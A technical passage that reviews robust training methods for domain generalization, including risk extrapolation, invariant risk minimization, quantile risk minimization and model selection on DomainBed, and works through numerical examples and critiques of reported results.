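REx also responds when only the distribution of inputs changes. Suppose a small model can lower its error on daylight photographs only by raising it on infrared ones. Its error is $0.4p$ on daylight photographs and $0.4(1-p)$ on infrared ones, and training sets $p$ between 0 and 1. Daylight photographs make up 70 percent of one training domain and 90 percent of the other. ERM and group DRO both give $p=0$, with errors of 0.12 in the first domain and 0.04 in the second, but this model errs on 40 percent of photographs in an all-infrared target. Requiring strictly equal risks in the training domains gives $p=0.5$ and an error of 0.20 in every mixture. Krueger and colleagues prove the general form of this example, in which equal risks minimize the worst-case risk over all proportions.

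The benefit depends on limited capacity or limited data, because a model that could classify both kinds of photograph perfectly would face no trade-off.

### Recovering the causes of the label

In Colored MNIST, the digit's shape helps determine the label, and the label determines the colour. REx therefore relies on a cause of the label when it chooses shape, and ignores an effect of it. Krueger and colleagues prove two theorems about when this happens. They assume that the inputs include all direct causes of the label, that the domains differ only through interventions on the inputs, and that the irreducible error is the same for every input. An intervention changes how some inputs arise but not how the label depends on its causes. In both theorems, a model satisfies REx if it has the lowest risk among models whose risk is exactly the same in every domain.

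The first theorem covers linear systems, where each variable is a linear function of others plus Gaussian noise and the loss is squared error. If the domains include three interventions on each input, each fixing it at a different value, then a linear model that satisfies REx has exactly the causal coefficients. To see why, suppose some coefficients are wrong, and take the last input in causal order that has a wrong one. Changing this input does not affect the other inputs with wrong coefficients, so when an intervention fixes it at $x$, the model's risk is a quadratic function of $x$. A quadratic can take the same value at no more than two points, but REx requires the risks to be equal at all three, so the coefficient cannot be wrong. Because each input needs three interventions, a model with 1,600 inputs would need 4,800.

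The second theorem allows any causal mechanism and any model. It requires a strictly proper loss, one that is lowest only when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. It also requires the model's risk to be equal under every possible intervention on the inputs. If the model's prediction at some input differs from the mechanism's, an intervention that always produces that input reveals the difference. This requires infinitely many domains, and Krueger and colleagues offer the result only as insight into the principle. Even with all those domains, ERM is not guaranteed to learn the causal mechanism, because its solution depends on how much data comes from each domain.

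### When some domains are noisier

Equal irreducible error is a strong assumption. Suppose annotators mislabel 10 percent of images in one domain and 30 percent in another. A classifier that always gives the correct answer has measured errors of 0.1 and 0.3, so its V-REx objective is $0.40+0.01\beta$. A coin flip has an error of 0.5 in both domains and an objective of 1.0. The coin flip therefore has the lower V-REx objective once $\beta$ exceeds 60, and the lower minimax REx objective once $\lambda_{\min}$ falls below −1. In the two-rule comparison on Colored MNIST, $\beta$ had to exceed 80 to remove colour, and a penalty that strong would favour the coin flip here.

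With a regression task, REx can choose an effect of the label instead of its cause. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, $x_1$ causes $y$ and $y$ causes $x_2$:

$$x_1\sim N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad y=x_1+N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad x_2=y+N(0,1).$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. Predicting $y$ from $x_1$ gives mean squared errors of 10 and 20. Predicting it from $x_2$ gives an error of 1 in both domains, so REx chooses $x_2$ because its risks are both equal and lower. If something in the target domain sets $x_2$ to a million, the prediction from $x_2$ is wrong by about a million, while the prediction from $x_1$ is as good as before.

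Krueger and colleagues confirm this weakness in simulations. REx recovered the causal coefficients almost exactly when the noise in the effects varied between domains, but not when the noise in the label varied. In one set-up of the latter kind, its coefficients on the effects had a mean squared error of 19.2, compared with 0.10 for invariant risk minimization. They tried subtracting each domain's label variance from its risk, but this did not solve the problem and worsened results where REx had succeeded.

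### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) avoids the mistake in the regression example because it requires something other than equal risks. It looks for a representation $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ on top of it such that $w$ is the best possible use of $\Phi$ in every training domain:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

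The best coefficient for predicting $y$ from $x_1$ alone is 1 in both domains, so $x_1$ meets IRM's condition even though its risk differs between them. For $x_2$ alone, the best coefficient is 0.952 in one domain and 0.976 in the other. IRM therefore rejects $x_2$, although its risk is the same in both domains.

The constraint contains a separate optimisation for each domain, which makes it hard to train a network with. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1:

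$$\min_\Phi\sum_e\Big[R_e(\Phi)+\kappa\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole model, $w$ is a single number that multiplies its output, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. If changing $w$ slightly from 1 would lower the risk in some domain, the model is not optimally scaled for that domain, and the penalty is positive.

On Colored MNIST with the logistic loss, a classifier's output is the log-odds of a label. For a classifier that uses only colour, the best log-odds are ln 4 ≈ 1.39 in the first domain and ln 9 ≈ 2.20 in the second. Fitting it to the pooled data gives 1.73, which is too confident for the first domain and not confident enough for the second. The derivatives of its risk with respect to $w$ are 0.087 in the first domain and −0.087 in the second. For a classifier that uses only shape, the best log-odds are ln 3 ≈ 1.10 in both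 domains, so both derivatives are zero. The IRMv1 objective is lower for this shape classifier than for the pooled colour classifier once $\kappa$ exceeds about 19. With the same loss, the V-REx objective is lower for the shape classifier once $\beta$ exceeds about 37.

IRM has an advantage when noise varies but the average label for given features does not. This happens in regression when the extra noise has a mean of zero, and in classification when the inputs reveal which examples are noisy. Suppose the correct label is certain for clear photographs, while blurred ones are equally likely to have either of two labels. If 20 percent of photographs are blurred in one domain and 60 percent in the other, the best achievable errors are 0.1 and 0.3, but a model that is confident only on clear photographs is optimal in both domains, so it satisfies IRM. Mislabelling by annotators, however, changes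 the probability of each label for the same image, so IRMv1 penalises the correct classifier too.

REx has an advantage over IRM under covariate shift, where the label distribution for each input is the same in every domain. In that case, a model that uses all the inputs already satisfies IRM's condition, so the condition does not push the model to improve on rare inputs.

### How many domains IRM needs

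Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, invariance across the training domains extends to all domains if the training domains are numerous and varied enough. They require at least $d-r+d/r$ domains for $d$ inputs and a representation of rank $r$, which is 100 domains for 100 inputs and a rank of 10. They report that two domains were often enough in their experiments.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and $d_e$ others have a relation that varies between domains. All features are Gaussian, and the learner has unlimited data from each domain. In the linear case, IRM's best solution ignores the varying features if and only if the number of training domains exceeds $d_e$.

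With too few training domains, changes in the varying features can cancel out. Suppose two such features each have a variance of 1, and their means for positive examples are (2, 1) in one domain and (1, 2) in the other, with the signs reversed for negative examples. Each feature is more informative in one domain than in the other, but their sum has a mean of 3 for positive examples in both. The best classifier based on the sum is the same in both domains, so it satisfies IRM's constraint. Adding the sum to the stable features also lowers the training risk, so this solution scores better under IRM than the correct one, which uses only the stable features. In a new domain with means of (−2, −1), the sum predicts the wrong label. Each further training domain adds an equation that such a combination must satisfy, and with more domains than varying features, there is generally no solution. Colored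 MNIST has two domains and one varying feature, colour, which may explain why IRM can succeed there.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that uses only the stable features close to the training domains and behaves like ERM everywhere else. It differs from the ideal classifier on at most a fraction

$$\exp\!\big(-d_e\min(\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big)$$

of the training data, where $\epsilon>1$ controls how far the region around each domain extends. For $d_e=1{,}000$ and $\epsilon=1.5$, the fraction is about $3\times10^{-14}$, so no realistic training set would contain an example that reveals the difference. The IRMv1 penalty is correspondingly tiny. But on a domain far enough from all the training domains, the classifier is ERM on almost every input. If the varying features' relation to the label reverses strongly enough there, its error can exceed 97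 percent.

Rosenfeld and colleagues state that all these results extend to similar objectives, including the variance penalty of REx. The nonlinear result extends to REx because a classifier that matches the ideal one on nearly all the training data also has nearly the same risks. Although the theorem does not prove that gradient descent would find such a classifier, it shows that a low penalty on the training domains is no evidence of invariance beyond them.

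*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath et al., 2021) also shows that IRMv1 can accept models that the full IRM definition rejects, because it tests only whether a linear rescaling of the output would help. These models can generalise worse than unconstrained ERM. The paper describes IRM as extremely fragile to sampling, because a model that is invariant on the full distributions may not be invariant on finite samples from them. Sampling error affects REx too. With 1,000 examples from each domain, the shape classifier's two measured errors typically differ by about 0.02 by chance. At $\beta=10{,}000$, this difference adds about 0.9 on average to an objective that would otherwise be 0.5.

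### Results on Colored MNIST

The table shows percentage accuracies from Krueger and colleagues' 2020 experiments. Because of the flipped labels, no classifier that ignores colour can exceed 75 percent.

| Method | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Minimax REx | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5 | 73.0 |

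The gap of more than 40 points between the first three methods and the next two agrees with the calculations above. The test accuracies of V-REx, IRM and minimax REx differ by at most 2.6 points, and their reported margins range from 0.9 to 2.5 points.

According to a note to the original table, some of its results came from tuning on the test set. The REx runs also used the exact settings from Arjovsky and colleagues' IRM experiment, with only the penalty replaced. The table is therefore evidence that these penalties can remove a model's reliance on colour with suitable settings, but a developer without test data may not find those settings. On the DomainBed benchmark, with settings chosen using only the training domains, V-REx, IRM and ERM all scored about 52 percent on Colored MNIST.

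Good settings can be rare. Krueger and colleagues made three harder versions of the dataset by also varying the proportions of classes, digits or shades of colour between the training domains, and tried 340 random settings at each level of imbalance. At selected strong levels, V-REx beat chance in 4.4, 23.7 and 2.0 percent of trials on the three versions, respectively, while IRM never did. V-REx thus handled covariate shift better than IRM, as the theory suggests.

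The timing of the penalty matters as well. A strong penalty at the start pushes the network towards a constant prediction, which equalises the risks but is useless. If the penalty comes too late, the network has already memorised the training data, and there are no differences in risk left for IRM or REx to reduce. With enough training, plain ERM drove both penalties down even though its objective didn't include them. The best results came from raising the penalty after about 100 epochs, when accuracy on held-out data from the training domains began to fall behind training accuracy. A developer can detect this gap without test data, but Krueger and colleagues derived the rule from Colored MNIST itself and say that it needs testing on other tasks.

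### Other tests of extrapolation

In their reinforcement learning experiments, Krueger and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters on a separate task. They trained simulated robots whose observations combined a noisy version of the robot's state with a clean copy of one or two of its coordinates. They multiplied the copy by 1 in one training domain, 2 in the other and 3 in the test domain, so a model that relied on it would misjudge its scale in the test domain. REx outperformed IRM and ERM on both reported tasks, averaged over ten runs. Because the test runs did not guide the tuning, this is better evidence for REx than the Colored MNIST table, though it covers only two simulated tasks.

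In *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics*, Yuan, Park and Lejeune (2022) compared ordinary training (ERM) with IRM, REx and a method that aligns gradients between domains. The models had to predict how much energy a block of uneven material stores when stretched. In the covariate-shift experiment, the stiffest parts of the block were 100 or 90 times as stiff as the background in the training domains, and 75 or 50 times as stiff in the test domains. The test domains therefore extended the change between the training domains, as REx assumes. Across this and two other kinds of shift, the specialised methods beat ERM in most cases, but they conclude that more robust methods are still needed.

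### A game in which ERM is optimal

A theoretical result seems to contradict the case for REx. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, study a game with $T$ rounds. In each round, a learner chooses parameters $\theta_t$, and an adversary then chooses a weighted combination of known domains, which gives a risk $f_t$. The learner's regret is its total risk minus that of the best fixed parameters in hindsight:

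$$\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(\theta_t)-\min_\theta\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(\theta).$$

The risk in each domain must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed quadratic.

If the adversary can choose only mixtures, the lowest regret any learner can guarantee grows as $\log T$, and ERM on all the domains seen achieves this rate. If the adversary can also use negative weights down to a fixed limit, as in minimax REx, the game becomes much harder because subtracting one convex risk from another can produce a function that is not convex. An adversary that responds to the learner's choices can then force regret proportional to $T$, so the average regret per round does not approach zero.

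The researchers therefore consider an adversary that fixes all its choices in advance. Regret must still grow at least as fast as $\sqrt T$, and a noisy version of ERM matches this rate if it can solve the necessary non-convex optimisation problems. However, achieving any regret that grows more slowly than $T$ is NP-hard. Ignoring constant factors, the average regret after 10,000 rounds is about 0.001 for mixtures and 0.01 for extrapolations. Extrapolation is therefore much harder computationally but needs only moderately more experience.

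These results do not imply that ERM is best for a single deployment, because the learner in the game can retrain after every round. The two Colored MNIST classifiers illustrate the difference, although their 0-1 loss does not meet the convexity assumption. Suppose ERM has seen both training domains and then faces the test domain repeatedly. In the first test round, it uses colour and misclassifies 90 percent of images. The errors summed over the three rounds are then 1.20 for colour and 0.75 for shape, so ERM switches to shape. The first test round hardly affects the average error over thousands of rounds, but it determines the entire test error for a developer who deploys a model once.

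For a single round, minimax REx is optimal by definition against the extrapolations in its own set. Rosenfeld and colleagues question whether such sets are a good model of new domains, since the adversary always chooses from a short list of extreme combinations. Their theorems also do not cover neural networks, whose risks are not convex. Whether REx beats ERM in practice therefore depends on how closely the new domain continues the differences among the training domains, and on whether the developer can choose the penalty without seeing that domain.

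## How to decide how much the worst domains should count

Group DRO and REx train against the worst domain in a set. A developer can instead assume that domains are drawn at random. If the training hospitals and the next hospital are drawn independently from the same distribution, a model's risk at the next hospital is a random variable, and its risks at the training hospitals are samples from the same distribution of risks. The developer has to choose which summary of that distribution to minimise.

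Suppose there are ten equally likely domains. Model A has a risk of 0.10 on nine and 0.60 on the tenth. Model B has a risk of 0.20 on all ten. The 90 percent quantile in the table is the smallest value such that at least 90 percent of domains have a risk at or below it. The CVaR averages the risk over the worst domains, not the worst examples.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
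| Mean | 0.15 | 0.20 | A |
| 90 percent quantile | 0.10 | 0.20 | A |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 0.30 | 0.20 | B |
| CVaR of the worst two domains | 0.35 | 0.20 | B |
| Maximum | 0.60 | 0.20 | B |

Every summary leaves something out. The mean would be the same if A had a risk of 0.15 in every domain. The 90 percent quantile would still be 0.10 if A got every example in the tenth domain wrong. With A's original risks, the quantile rises from 0.10 to 0.60 if the developer chooses 91 percent instead of 90. The CVaR of the worst two domains would not change if A made no errors on the other eight. The maximum depends only on the worst domain, however rare it is.

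A stranger defect of the standard deviation is that unusually good domains also raise it. If model C matches B on nine domains and makes no errors on the tenth, it does at least as well as B on every domain, but its mean error is 0.18 and its standard deviation is 0.06, for a sum of 0.24.

The right summary depends partly on whom the errors affect. A company that uses the model on all ten domains, and is harmed equally by every error, has reason to choose A. A hospital that uses the model only on its own patients doesn't benefit from low error elsewhere.

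### Quantile risk minimization

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, argue that the mean gives too little protection and the worst case too much. They look for the model with the lowest risk level $t$ that holds on a new domain with probability $\alpha$:

$$\min_{\theta,\,t}\; t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{e}\big\{R_e(\theta)\le t\big\}\ge\alpha.$$

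At $\alpha=1$ this is the worst-case problem, apart from domains that have probability zero. At $\alpha=0.5$ it minimises the median.

The developer has only $m$ training risks from which to estimate the quantile. Taken as they stand, these risks imply that no new domain can be worse than the worst one in training. The algorithm, empirical quantile risk minimization (EQRM), therefore smooths them:

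1. Compute the model's average loss on each training domain.
2. Replace each of these risks with a narrow normal curve centred on it, and average the curves.
3. Find the value below which a share $\alpha$ of the smoothed distribution lies.
4. Take a gradient step that lowers this value, and repeat.

The width of the curves can change which model is chosen. One standard rule sets it to $(4/3m)^{1/5}$ times the standard deviation of the risks, which is 0.106 for model A. A's smoothed 90 percent quantile is then 0.39, while B's stays at 0.20 because its risks do not vary. The choice at 90 percent therefore switches from A to B, and A stays ahead only for $\alpha$ below about 0.75. Silverman's rule, which Eastwood and colleagues also use, replaces the standard deviation with the spread of the middle half of the risks if that is smaller. For A this spread is zero, so there is no smoothing and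 A wins again at 90 percent.

If the developer assumes that the risks follow a normal distribution, the quantile is simply

$$\bar R+\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\,\mathrm{sd}(R),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the standard normal distribution, about 1.28 at 90 percent and 2.33 at 99 percent. It grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1, so the standard deviation has to shrink to zero. EQRM then selects the model with the lowest risk among those whose risks are equal on all training domains, provided the class contains such a model. V-REx has the same limit.

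That limit is not the worst-case solution. A model with a risk of 0.10 on nine domains and 0.15 on the tenth beats B everywhere, but B's risks are equal, so B wins in the limit. (Under the normal formula, $\alpha$ would have to be within about a billionth of 1.)

Eastwood and colleagues also prove that in a linear model with squared error, the limit recovers the causal coefficients, without the three interventions per input that Krueger and colleagues required. The theorem assumes that the causal model's risk is equal in every domain and that no other linear model has equal risks that are as low. The second assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion, although several kinds of intervention satisfy it.

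### What the experiments found

In a simulation with 1,000 training domains and 200,000 examples from each, the model trained for a given $\alpha$ had the lowest risk at the matching quantile. The estimates became less accurate with fewer domains.

Colored MNIST has only two training domains. EQRM reached 71.4 percent on the test domain when training began with a period of ERM, and 53.4 percent without it. V-REx scored 71.6 percent with that period and 55.2 percent without it. Under the normal formula with 0-1 loss, the shape classifier scores better than the colour classifier once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.92. But two domains are too few to estimate performance on 92 percent of domains, so here $\alpha$ only sets the strength of a penalty.

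The iWildCam dataset is a better test, with photographs from 243 cameras for training and 48 others for testing. The table gives the loss on the test cameras.

| Method | Mean | Median | 90 percent quantile | 99 percent quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 4.99 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.29 | 5.54 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.5$ | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.04 | 4.11 |
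| EQRM, $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.99$ | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 3.55 |

The matching values of $\alpha$ give the lowest 90 and 99 percent quantiles, as the theory suggests, but not the lowest median. EQRM also has a lower mean than ERM, which the theory does not predict. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or that the test cameras are harder than the training ones. If the test cameras are harder, they do not come from the same distribution as the training cameras, and $\alpha$ no longer has its exact meaning.

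On a dataset of molecules with more than 43,000 test domains, the results were closer to the expected trade-off. ERM had the lowest mean loss, 0.051 against 0.053 for EQRM at $\alpha=0.99$, but EQRM cut the loss on the worst domain from 16.0 to 7.2.

### Penalising the standard deviation

*Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) minimises $\bar R + c\,\mathrm{sd}(R)$ for a chosen strength $c$. The standard deviation, unlike the variance that V-REx penalises, has the same units as the risk, which makes $c$ easier to interpret.

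The objective can be interpreted using the chi-square uncertainty set described earlier, with domains in place of examples and $c$ in place of $\sqrt{2\rho}$. For model A, the worst-case weights, relative to an equal share, are $1-c/3$ on each of the nine good domains and $1+3c$ on the bad one. At $c=3$, all the weight is on the bad domain and the objective equals the maximum risk, 0.60. Above $c=3$, the good domains have negative weights and the objective exceeds every training risk, as in REx. Negative weights also explain the odd result for model C, because the weight on its perfect domain turns negative at $c=1/3$, exactly where C falls behind B.

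Xie and colleagues describe their method as equivalent to minimax REx, which is true for two domains when $c=1-2\lambda_{\min}$. With more than two domains, the value of $c$ that makes the two objectives equal depends on the model. To match group DRO, for instance, $c$ must be 3 for model A but 1/3 for model C, so the two objectives can rank models differently.

They also propose setting $c=1.96/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of domains. When $m$ is large, this makes the objective an upper limit on the mean risk over all domains, with about 97.5 percent confidence. The rule guards against having seen too few domains, but its protection against bad domains weakens as $m$ grows. If one domain in ten is bad for model A, the rule gives $c=0.36$ with 30 domains, which favours B, and $c=0.31$ with 40, which favours A. A developer who wanted to limit the 97.5 percent quantile of the risks, and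 assumed a normal distribution, would need $c=1.96$ regardless of the number of domains.

Xie and colleagues applied the rule to PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, training on three of the four styles each time. For three domains the rule gives $c=1.13$, but its approximation needs far more domains than that. Even if the risks were exactly normal, the correct value would be 3.04. Averaged over the four choices of training styles, accuracy on the worst style was 87.0 percent, compared with 86.7 for group DRO and 86.2 for ERM. These differences are smaller than the variation between repetitions, and each figure comes from the point in training where the method did best on the test data. Raising $c$ to 10 made almost no difference, and raising it to 100 lowered accuracy to 83.5 percent. On VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, the method did not consistently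 improve on ERM.

### Leaving the choice to the person who deploys the model

An engineer who trains a diagnostic model on data from European hospitals may not know whether doctors will use it in Europe or elsewhere. Singh, Chau and colleagues argue in *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* (2024) that she should then let the doctors choose how cautious the model is. Their model takes a caution level $u$ between 0 and 1 as an extra input, and its predictions at level $u$ should have a low CVaR over the worst fraction $1-u$ of the domains. Level 0 corresponds to the mean over all domains and level 1 to the worst domain. If the model could reproduce only A or B, it should behave like A for $u$ below 0.5 and like B above.

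Doctors could in principle set a separate weight for every domain. Singh and colleagues reject this because such weights are hard to interpret and would let a user put the most weight on the easiest domains, which a single caution level prevents.

Training has to serve all levels at once. Each step works as follows:

1. Sample several caution levels and compute the model's CVaR at each, using its predictions for that level.
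2. Find the weighting of the levels for which the combined gradient is shortest.
3. Move the parameters a small step against that gradient.

Unless the shortest combination of the gradients is zero, it points partly in the same direction as the gradient for every level, so a small enough step against it lowers all the CVaRs. A simpler method would weight the levels equally throughout training. If a model is flexible enough to be optimal at every level at once, either method could find that optimum, so any advantage over equal weighting must come from less flexible models or imperfect training.

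The evaluation measures regret, which is how much higher the model's CVaR is than that of a model trained for the chosen level. On bicycle rentals, with the four seasons of one year for training and those of the next for testing, these were the largest regrets at any level:

| Training | Largest regret |
|---|---|
| For the mean only | 4.81 |
| For the worst domain only | 0.66 |
| For all levels, weighted equally | 0.72 |
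| For all levels, with the method of Singh and colleagues | 0.42 |

Training for the worst domain did nearly as well as the flexible methods here, and better than one of them. On a version of Colored MNIST with ten training domains, the flexible model scored 95.8 percent where colour was related to the label as in most of the training data, and 70.3 percent where that relationship was fully reversed. ERM scored 96.1 and 28.3 percent, and V-REx scored 72.7 and 68.5 percent. But the flexible model's two scores come from different caution levels, so the comparison assumes the user knows which kind of domain she is in.

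Singh and colleagues acknowledge that users may struggle to state their level of caution and that training takes more computation. Their bound on the excess risk depends on the number of examples per domain and the number of sampled caution levels, but not on the number of domains. It therefore applies only to the summary over the training domains and does not cover new ones. The proof also assumes that the summary is linear in the risks, but CVaR is not linear because its weights depend on which domains are worst.

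They also cite the statistician Peter Walley's objection to assuming any distribution over domains. If domains come from one distribution, each new example from a new domain comes from one overall mixture, which is the ordinary assumption of machine learning. This is exactly right for the mean, but quantiles keep a separate meaning because a hospital draws all its patients from one domain, not from the mixture.

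### How many domains a guarantee needs

More examples from the same domains make the risk estimate for each domain more precise but do not show how often bad domains occur. Suppose the ten domains in the opening example are a random sample from a larger population. With one bad domain in ten, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of bad domains in that population runs from 0.3 to 45 percent. Model A has the lower mean risk only if the share is below 20 percent, so ten domains are too few to determine even which model has the lower mean risk, however many examples each domain contains.

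Published bounds can obscure this. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, restate a 2024 bound by Gouk and colleagues on the gap between the mean risk over all domains and the average training risk. Besides two terms for the complexity of the model class, it contains

$$5\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2mn}},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples per domain and $\delta$ the permitted probability of failure. In this form the bound cannot be correct. Take a single fixed model, for which the complexity terms are zero, and let it get everything right on half of all domains and everything wrong on the other half. With ten domains, 10,000 examples from each and $\delta=0.05$, the bound allows a gap of 0.02. The gap is larger whenever four or fewer of the ten domains are bad, which happens 38 percent of the time.

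For a fixed model, Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid limit of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2m}$, which does not depend on $n$. The limit is 0.39 for ten domains and falls to 0.05 only with about 600. Wang and colleagues criticise existing theory for failing to separate the two levels. They derive a bound with a separate term for domains, which depends on how similar the domains are in the model's representation space and on the curvature of that space.

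Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization*, also treat the sources and the target as draws from one distribution over distributions. They fit a ball around the source distributions, set its size according to how cautious they want to be, and minimise the worst expected loss over the distributions inside it. They report that their asymptotic guarantee does not require the number of examples per source to grow without limit.

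Putting an upper limit on a high quantile of risk takes more domains than one might expect. The largest observed risk is a valid upper limit on the 95 percent quantile unless the risks of all $m$ domains fall below that quantile. Each domain's risk does so with probability at most 0.95, so all $m$ do with probability at most $0.95^m$.

| Independent domains | Confidence that the largest observed risk reaches the 95 percent quantile |
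|---|---|
| 3 | 14 percent |
| 10 | 40 percent |
| 20 | 64 percent |
| 59 | 95 percent |
| 100 | 99 percent |

A developer needs at least 59 independent domains to put an upper limit on the 95 percent quantile of risk with 95 percent confidence, and with exactly 59, that limit is the worst risk observed. The developer needs about 460 domains to estimate the quantile closely enough that the sample quantile falls between the true 93rd and 97th percentiles with the same confidence.

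These figures apply to a model fixed before anyone looks at the domains. If the developer picks the best of 1,000 models on the same domains, the number of domains required rises from 59 to 194. Training a network means choosing from a far larger set of models. Eastwood and colleagues prove a theorem that covers whole model classes. It would require about 130,000 domains to place a quantile within 5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, even with the smallest possible complexity term and no error from smoothing. They acknowledge that with few domains, $\alpha$ still controls caution but has a less precise meaning.

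The domains must also be independent, but real ones seldom are. Hospitals, for example, share funders and suppliers. Eastwood and colleagues suggest choosing 100 American hospitals at random, training on their data, and deploying the model in all American hospitals. Unlike a convenience sample, a random sample justifies the calculation until new hospitals open or old ones change. If the 100 hospitals belong to 20 chains, and a model's risk is the same throughout each chain, they count as only 20 independent domains, and the confidence falls from 99 percent to 64 percent.

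## How to select a model and check a claim of robustness

A developer who trains with V-REx has to choose the penalty $\beta$ and when to stop training, and other robust objectives have similar settings. The usual method is to try several settings and keep the model that does best on validation data. This is unreliable for domain generalization, because the validation data come from the training domains and the model has to work on others. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard model selection as a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and one that needs its own assumption about how the test domain relates to the training domains. They consider an algorithm incomplete until its developers specify how to choose its settings.

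### The three rules of DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a suite of seven image datasets, to compare algorithms under the same conditions. It offers three selection rules.

| Rule | How it chooses | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | Sets aside 20 percent of each training domain, pools these examples and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on them | Test examples resemble training examples |
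| Leave-one-domain-out | Trains once without each training domain, averages the accuracies on the omitted domains, and retrains on all of them with the best settings | Training and test domains come from one distribution over domains |
| Test-domain validation (oracle) | Keeps the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the test domain | The developer has labels from the test domain |

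Oracle selection chooses a model using data from the test domain. Domain generalization doesn't allow access to that data, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept oracle selection as a valid benchmarking method. They report its results to show what an algorithm could reach with better selection, and they limit each algorithm to 20 queries of the test domain, with no early stopping.

For every dataset, DomainBed holds out one domain, trains on the rest, and repeats this for each domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings for each of nine algorithms and ran the study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives average accuracy over all seven datasets, in percent. CORAL and MMD make the distribution of features similar across domains.

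| Selection rule | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 67.2 (CORAL) |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 64.7 (MMD) |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.2 | 68.4 | 69.4 (MMD) |

No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point under any selection rule. Changing the rule moved ERM's average by five points, so the choice of rule mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Leave-one-domain-out selection did worst, although its assumption seems closer to the real task. One likely reason is that its trial models train on fewer domains than the final model does.

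ERM also beat the best earlier results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them. On PACS, for example, it scored 85.7 percent against 84.5 for a specialised method. They attribute this to a larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning, which they acknowledge might also help competing methods. They called ERM state of the art in the first version of their paper, but described its performance as competitive in the published version. Later runs of the suite gave similar figures. *SAND-mask*, a 2021 paper on another training method, reports ERM averages across the same seven datasets of 66.6 percent with training-domain validation and 68.7 with oracle selection.

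### Colored MNIST under each rule

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* first reported a score of 68.7 percent for V-REx on Colored MNIST. On DomainBed, with training-domain validation, V-REx scored 52.1 percent and ERM scored 52.0 percent.

Model selection explains only part of the difference between 68.7 and 52.1. The 68.7 is V-REx's accuracy on the one domain where colour is reversed, with settings tuned on the test set. The 52.1 is an average over three tests, each with a different domain held out. In two of them, the reversed domain is part of the training data. Colour then agrees with the label in only about half the training images, so even ERM learns shape, which can give up to 75 percent accuracy. When the reversed domain is held out, ERM learns colour and gets about 10 percent right. The average of 75, 75 and 10 is 53, so a score of 52 probably combines two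 results near 75 percent with one near 10 percent. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that its baselines had high accuracy on the two ordinary domains and low accuracy on the reversed one.

The selection rule can cause this failure even if V-REx works. With the reversed domain held out, a network that uses colour is right on 85 percent of the validation images, while one that uses shape is right on at most 75 percent. If V-REx's 20 settings produce both kinds of network, training-domain validation selects one that uses colour.

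| Selection rule | ERM | Group DRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 52.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2 | 32.2 | 36.3 |
| Oracle | 58.5 | 61.2 | 70.2 |

Leave-one-domain-out does even worse here because there are so few domains. With two training domains, each trial model trains on only one, so V-REx would have no second risk to compare. Suppose the two are an ordinary domain and the reversed one. A model trained on either learns to classify by colour and gets 10 or 20 percent right on the other, while a model that has learned nothing gets 50 percent. The rule therefore favours settings under which models learn too little, which would explain averages in the thirties.

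IRM's accuracy of 70.2 percent under oracle selection confirms that some of the networks it trains ignore colour, and a few labelled images from the target domain would be enough to identify them. On 20 labelled images from the reversed domain, a network that relies on colour would get about 2 right, while one that relies on shape would get about 15.

### V-REx on the other datasets

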